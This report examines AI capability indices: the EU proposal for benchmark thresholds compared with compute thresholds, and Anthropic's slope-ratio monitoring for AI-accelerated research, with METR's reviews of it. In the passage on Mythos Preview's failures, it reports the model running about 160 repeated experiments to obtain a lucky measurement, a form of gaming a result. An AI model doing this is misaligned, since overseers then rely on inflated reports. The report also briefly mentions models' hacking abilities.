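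Safety benchmarks are also less developed than capability benchmarks. Vanschoren describes testing for cyberattacks as fairly mature, but testing for manipulation and loss of control as still at an early stage. The main example for loss of control is METR's time horizon, which doesn't measure whether an agent would resist human control.

Some of these safety benchmarks test whether a model refuses harmful requests, which depends heavily on its safeguards. The European Commission holds that safeguards can reduce a systemic risk but generally don't remove a model from the systemic-risk category. A good safety score would therefore rarely be a reason to remove a model from the category, although a bad score could be a reason to add one.

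### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute is still the best measure for identifying models that need further scrutiny, because it correlates with capability and risk, outsiders can verify it, and it can be measured before there is a model to benchmark. The Commission expects companies to estimate compute before a large training run begins. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) propose that companies notify regulators when they commit the resources for training, and that regulators review the threshold regularly.

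Two models in the table show what a compute filter can miss. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, nearly four times the legal threshold, but the model scores well below GPT-4o. DeepSeek-V3 scores 1.827, well above GPT-4o. Its developer reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens of training data. The usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token gives

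6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴

or about a third of the threshold. Compute alone would cover the weaker model and miss the stronger one.

Compute is therefore better for deciding which companies must notify the regulator early than for deciding which models are exempt. Benchmarks could correct mistakes in both directions. Meta could have used a low score to contest its model's classification, and the Commission could have used a high score to designate DeepSeek-V3. The Act already allows both uses, so they don't have to wait for agreement on a single legal threshold for benchmarks.

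### What the Commission has adopted

When the Joint Research Centre released the proposal and five related studies in October 2025, the European Commission said it expected them to inform its work on the AI Act. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted a benchmark threshold or changed the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold.

Pressure to revise the compute threshold began earlier. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in July 2025 that France and Germany wanted it raised to ease the burden on local companies, and that the Commission planned to brief member states on an update in September. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without a new law. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities but places the criteria for systemic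 risk among the "de-prioritised" items. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in April that tens of models would probably exceed the threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to an update.

The Commission has made more progress on enforcement. Its AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office can now run its own evaluations, but Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, points out that companies' own criteria still partly determine what "frontier" and "safe" mean. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes a November open letter whose signatories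 object that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about compute and test results. A benchmark threshold would require the same ability to verify claims, because a company just above the threshold would gain the most from a slightly lower score.

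## Anthropic's use of a capability index to watch for faster AI progress

The European proposal compares models at a single moment. Anthropic uses a similar index to measure how fast its models are improving, because a sudden speed-up could mean AI has begun to accelerate its own development. Its index is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI publishes and updates with new benchmark results.

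### One scale for models and benchmarks

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method behind the index. The method was designed to compare models from different years, which have rarely been tested on the same benchmarks. Nearly every model from 2020 would score zero on a benchmark that separates the best models of 2025, and those newer models would get almost perfect scores on many older benchmarks.

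Examiners have the same problem when they compare people who answered different questions. Item response theory solves it by giving each person an ability and each question a difficulty, and estimating both from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Ho and colleagues apply the idea to models and whole benchmarks:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* sets how steeply scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The curve flattens near 0% and 100%, so a benchmark gives little information about models far above or below that difficulty.

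In an invented example, model P has a score only on an easy benchmark, model Q only on a hard one, and model R on both. Each benchmark has *α* = 1, and the easy one has difficulty 0.

| Model | Easy benchmark | Hard benchmark | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 73% | not taken | 1 |
| Q | not taken | 50% | 3 |
| R | 88% | 27% | 2 |

R's 88% on the easy benchmark puts its capability at 2. Given that capability, R's 27% on the hard benchmark means that the benchmark's difficulty is 3. Q scored 50% on the hard benchmark, so its capability is also 3. Q is well ahead of P, although its raw score is lower and the two were never tested on the same benchmark. The equation predicts that P would have scored 12% on the hard benchmark.

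With real data, a computer estimates all the values at once, choosing the ones that bring the predicted scores closest to the actual scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They dropped models with three or fewer scores, because such models do little to link the benchmarks. On their scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

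Item response theory normally uses answers to individual questions, but few benchmarks publish those, so Ho and colleagues use each model's average score on a benchmark. They acknowledge that with this approach, splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight.

### Average pace and changes of pace

In the main estimate, the capability of the best models rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. When Ho and colleagues refitted their statistical model on 100 random selections of the benchmarks, the median was 0.54, with an interval of 0.43 to 0.64. The average pace doesn't depend much on which of these benchmarks are included. But Ho and colleagues think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning, and selecting randomly from it cannot correct that. The starting date matters more, since adding models from before 2023 lowers the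 pace to 0.42.

Ho and colleagues also checked whether companies were tuning their models to well-known tests. Models scored 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that leading companies report than on benchmarks they don't. Ho and colleagues call this a sixth of a year's progress, but at 0.55 units a year it is more than a fifth, or about 2.6 months. The difference was not statistically significant, because random splits of the benchmarks often produced one just as large.

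Detecting a change of pace is much harder than measuring the average. In simulations with a moderate amount of noise, the method usually detected a doubling of the pace within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration in 38% of simulations that contained none. If one period in five contained a doubling and the method detected every one, 100 periods would produce 20 correct alarms and about 30 false ones. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate. On the real data, their method found a break in April 2024, after which growth was 1.95 times as fast, just short of the factor of two they required.

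### A slope ratio between 1.86 and 4.3

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) introduced the company's own version of the index. This version covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal. Only a few models and benchmarks connect the two datasets, so Anthropic warns against comparing its scores with Epoch's.

To look for acceleration, Anthropic fits one line to its leading models before a chosen break and another to those after it, then divides the later slope by the earlier one. It tried a break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

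A single unusual model can produce a range like this. Suppose a company releases six models at equal intervals, with scores of 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 8. The earlier slope is always 1. The later slope, fitted by least squares to the model at the break and everything after it, depends on how many ordinary models are included:

| Break at | Scores in the later line | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth model | 4, 8 | 4 |
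| Fourth model | 3, 4, 8 | 2.5 |
| Third model | 2, 3, 4, 8 | 1.9 |

An analyst looking for a doubling would find one with two of the breaks but not with the third. The analyst couldn't tell from any of the three ratios whether the company has changed pace or had one good release. A seventh model's score would help, because 9 would mean a return to the old pace and 12 would mean the new pace had continued.

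Anthropic checked its result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to see whether every model had looked like a break in the trend when it was new. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could give Mythos Preview's strengths more or less weight. Few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

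In the system card for its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic estimated that the earlier trend rose about 13.6 points a year and that Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Mythos Preview was therefore about five months ahead of that trend.

### What the threshold requires

Anthropic uses the index to help judge whether a model has crossed the capability threshold for automated AI research in the company's safety policy. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI automation dramatically speeds up progress, for example by fitting two years of progress into one.

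Anthropic uses the slope mainly to rule out acceleration. It reasons that if overall progress has not sped up, AI cannot be speeding it up much, and that if progress has sped up, the company must find out why. The first inference can fail if AI is offsetting a slowdown. Suppose researchers had used up the easier ideas, so that progress would have slowed to half its former pace without AI, and AI then doubled it. The slope ratio would still be 1. Anthropic wrote in September that its use of AI had been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress", which is a reason to take this possibility seriously.

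In April Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model. The main reason was that, in use, the model did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its harness. In one of the typical failures Anthropic described, the model made an attempt to speed up a program, then ran about 160 more experiments, mostly repeating identical code to get a lucky measurement. Formal tests were less useful, because recent models had passed the thresholds on all but one of the automated research tasks that Anthropic had used to rule out danger.

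Anthropic investigated the jump in the index by interviewing the people behind the advances it could identify, and concluded that AI had not helped much with those advances. These interviews are its most direct evidence, but the public cannot check them because Anthropic shared further details only with external reviewers. Anthropic also says that several research contributions by Mythos Preview that were initially reported as major turned out to be smaller.

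Anthropic also argues that the jump cannot show what Mythos Preview itself can do for research, because any help from AI in building it came from earlier models. That is correct, but it also seriously limits the index as a warning, because a model that greatly accelerates research will affect the slope only after it has helped to build its successors.

The last argument is about productivity. Technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic put the effect on overall progress below a factor of two, because research also needs computing power, and estimated that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift. If progress grows as a fixed power *e* of productivity, this means

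40^*e* = 2, so *e* ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain in productivity multiplies progress by 4^0.19, or about 1.3. With an exponent of 0.5, the same survey would imply that progress had already doubled. Anthropic gives no figure for the exponent, although its conclusion depends on it.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes the survey as nearly the only direct public evidence about the acceleration, and raises the questions of what employees were asked and how long they spent answering. METR later suspected that the employees had overestimated their gains. If so, Anthropic's conclusion is more likely to be right than the survey suggests, but the survey is poor evidence for or against it.

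### One jump or a new trend

If AI had begun to speed up its own development, later models should have scored further and further above the old trend. Anthropic tested this in June 2026 with Claude Mythos 5, and again in September, when its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 added two more models. The table shows the published scores with their 95% intervals.

| Model | June | September |
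|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 158.91 (156.19–162.84) | |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 161.29 (157.32–165.39) | 159.46 (156.30–165.46) |
| Claude Opus 5 | | 160.73 (157.35–167.11) |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | | 161.98 (158.20–169.00) |

In June, Mythos 5 was the same distance above the old trend as Mythos Preview had been. By September, Anthropic thought the jump was "a one-time event" that had shifted the whole trend line upward.

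One model's score would not have been enough to tell whether progress had sped up. In two months, scores rise about 2.3 points at the old pace and 4.5 at twice that pace, and the difference is smaller than the error on any of the scores. Mythos 5's score fell 1.8 points between June and September, when Anthropic refitted the index with updated data. That drop is larger than the 1.25-point gap between Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.

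Several models together are better evidence than one. Mythos 5 was 2.4 points above Mythos Preview in June, and Mythos 5.1 was 2.5 points above Mythos 5 in September. The two gains total 4.9 points in just under five months, compared with about 5.5 at the old pace and 11 at twice the old pace. These figures support Anthropic's view that the jump was a single step, at least up to September, but they don't show whether AI had helped to keep up the old pace.

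### Model 2 and the August risk report

The August 2026 risk report revealed an unreleased model, Model 2, which was more capable than Mythos 5 according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* notes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on the index, or about a month of progress, but made a big jump on a test of how well a model could substitute for Anthropic's researchers. Mowshowitz guesses that the index underrated the model because Anthropic had built it for internal use and had not trained it in many general skills.

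The substitution test is presumably CoBench, which Anthropic built from its own records. A model gets the company's code, logs and internal messages as they stood on a past date, and has to find the cause of a real problem that engineers solved. Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%. Mowshowitz reports that Mythos Preview scored 54.8% on the substitution test.

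CoBench and the index don't always rank models the same way. Mythos 5.1 is slightly ahead of Opus 5 on the index but slightly behind it on CoBench, and Mythos 5 is ahead of Mythos Preview on the index but scored lower on an earlier run of CoBench. CoBench is more directly relevant to the threshold, though it only tests how well models diagnose faults. It may also favor models that investigate for longer. Anthropic's staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful than Opus 5 for this kind of work, and the company suspects that Mythos 5.1 scored lower because it stopped investigating sooner.

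In the report, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence than before, and noted early signs of possible acceleration. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. This is a better comparison than the slope ratio because it takes into account how fast research would have been without AI. However, it is harder to check, since Anthropic removed many of the relevant measurements from the public version.

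Anthropic published some of the evidence in *When AI builds itself*, which reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase as of May 2026, up from a few percent before February 2025. But the share of code Claude writes is a poor measure of the pace of AI progress, because research can still be delayed by a shortage of computing power or by the time it takes someone to choose the right experiment.

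### What METR could check

METR has examined Anthropic's claims about automated research several times. METR (2026) reviewed the relevant section of the company's February risk report and published two versions of its review, one on the report as it first received it and another on the changes it expected. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic supplied nonpublic evidence, including some results of its monitoring for acceleration and the questions from a staff survey.

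In June METR ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 still made poor choices on a more open-ended research task. According to the excerpt in Anthropic's system card, METR believed Mythos 5 probably could not reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but said a more confident judgment would need more time, tests and information.

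METR's assessment of Mythos 5.1 in September relied mostly on what Anthropic told it, including scores on 212 benchmarks and an interview with an employee. In METR's own tests, the model was markedly better than its public predecessors at speeding up the training of a small language model, which is consistent with above-trend progress in some research skills. However, it was still below expert level at open-ended research and at judging conceptual arguments. METR again concluded that the model probably could not automate long projects.

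These findings support Anthropic's claim that its models cannot yet replace its researchers, but they provide weaker support for its claim about acceleration. METR said in September that it was not verifying compliance with any threshold, and it did not estimate how much the model sped up research.

METR directly addressed acceleration in an assessment dated 5 November 2026, which Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026) links to. Anthropic released the Fable and Mythos 5.2 models four days later, and again not everyone accepted its judgment. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) discusses Anthropic's position on automated research under a heading that accuses the company of gaslighting its readers.

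### The same order, a different slope

Capability indices rank models in largely the same order. A 2026 comparison found correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 between them. But similar rankings are little help in detecting acceleration. If one index scores four successive models 1, 2, 3 and 4, and another scores them 1, 2, 3 and 6, the rankings are identical but only the second index shows a jump.

Something similar happened with Mythos Preview. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside analysts estimated the model to be on trend on Epoch's public index, whereas Anthropic's version put it well above trend. This could be because Anthropic uses many private benchmarks and because the analysts compared the model with the faster trend Epoch has seen since early 2024. Todd still agrees with Anthropic's broader conclusion that AI has made researchers noticeably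 more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration.

Anthropic did not list the scores at first, so abstatisticalconsulting had to read them off a chart for *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*. The June and September cards print the scores, so outsiders can now check the trend. Anthropic could make the slope ratio more convincing by also setting the breaks and the benchmarks before it scores a new model.

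Epoch warns that its index, like the European one, can give a low score to a model that is very capable in one narrow field. Even among general models, Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

Suppose an index has ten benchmarks, one of them on cybersecurity, and all ten have a difficulty of 0 and an *α* of 1. A hacking specialist scores 95% on the cyber benchmark and 27% on each of the other nine, for an average of 34%. Its capability is about −0.7. A model that scores 50% on everything gets 0 and ranks higher. On the cyber benchmark alone, the specialist would get 2.9 and the other model would still get 0.

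Epoch also publishes a separate cybersecurity index, which can reveal a specialist like this. Such an index is useful even for a generally strong model like Mythos Preview, because scoring 5.8 points above the trend on a general index doesn't show how good the model is at hacking. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, exploited a set of flaws in the Firefox browser only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview could do it reliably. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release largely because of its hacking ability, though neither the general index nor the policy's thresholds required that decision.

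A cyber index still needs hard tests. Mythos Preview solved all 35 challenges that Anthropic used from the benchmark Cybench on all ten attempts, so Cybench can no longer measure how much better a newer model is. A single cyber score would also hide differences between types of attack. Outside testers found that Mythos Preview could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but not a simulated attack on industrial equipment.
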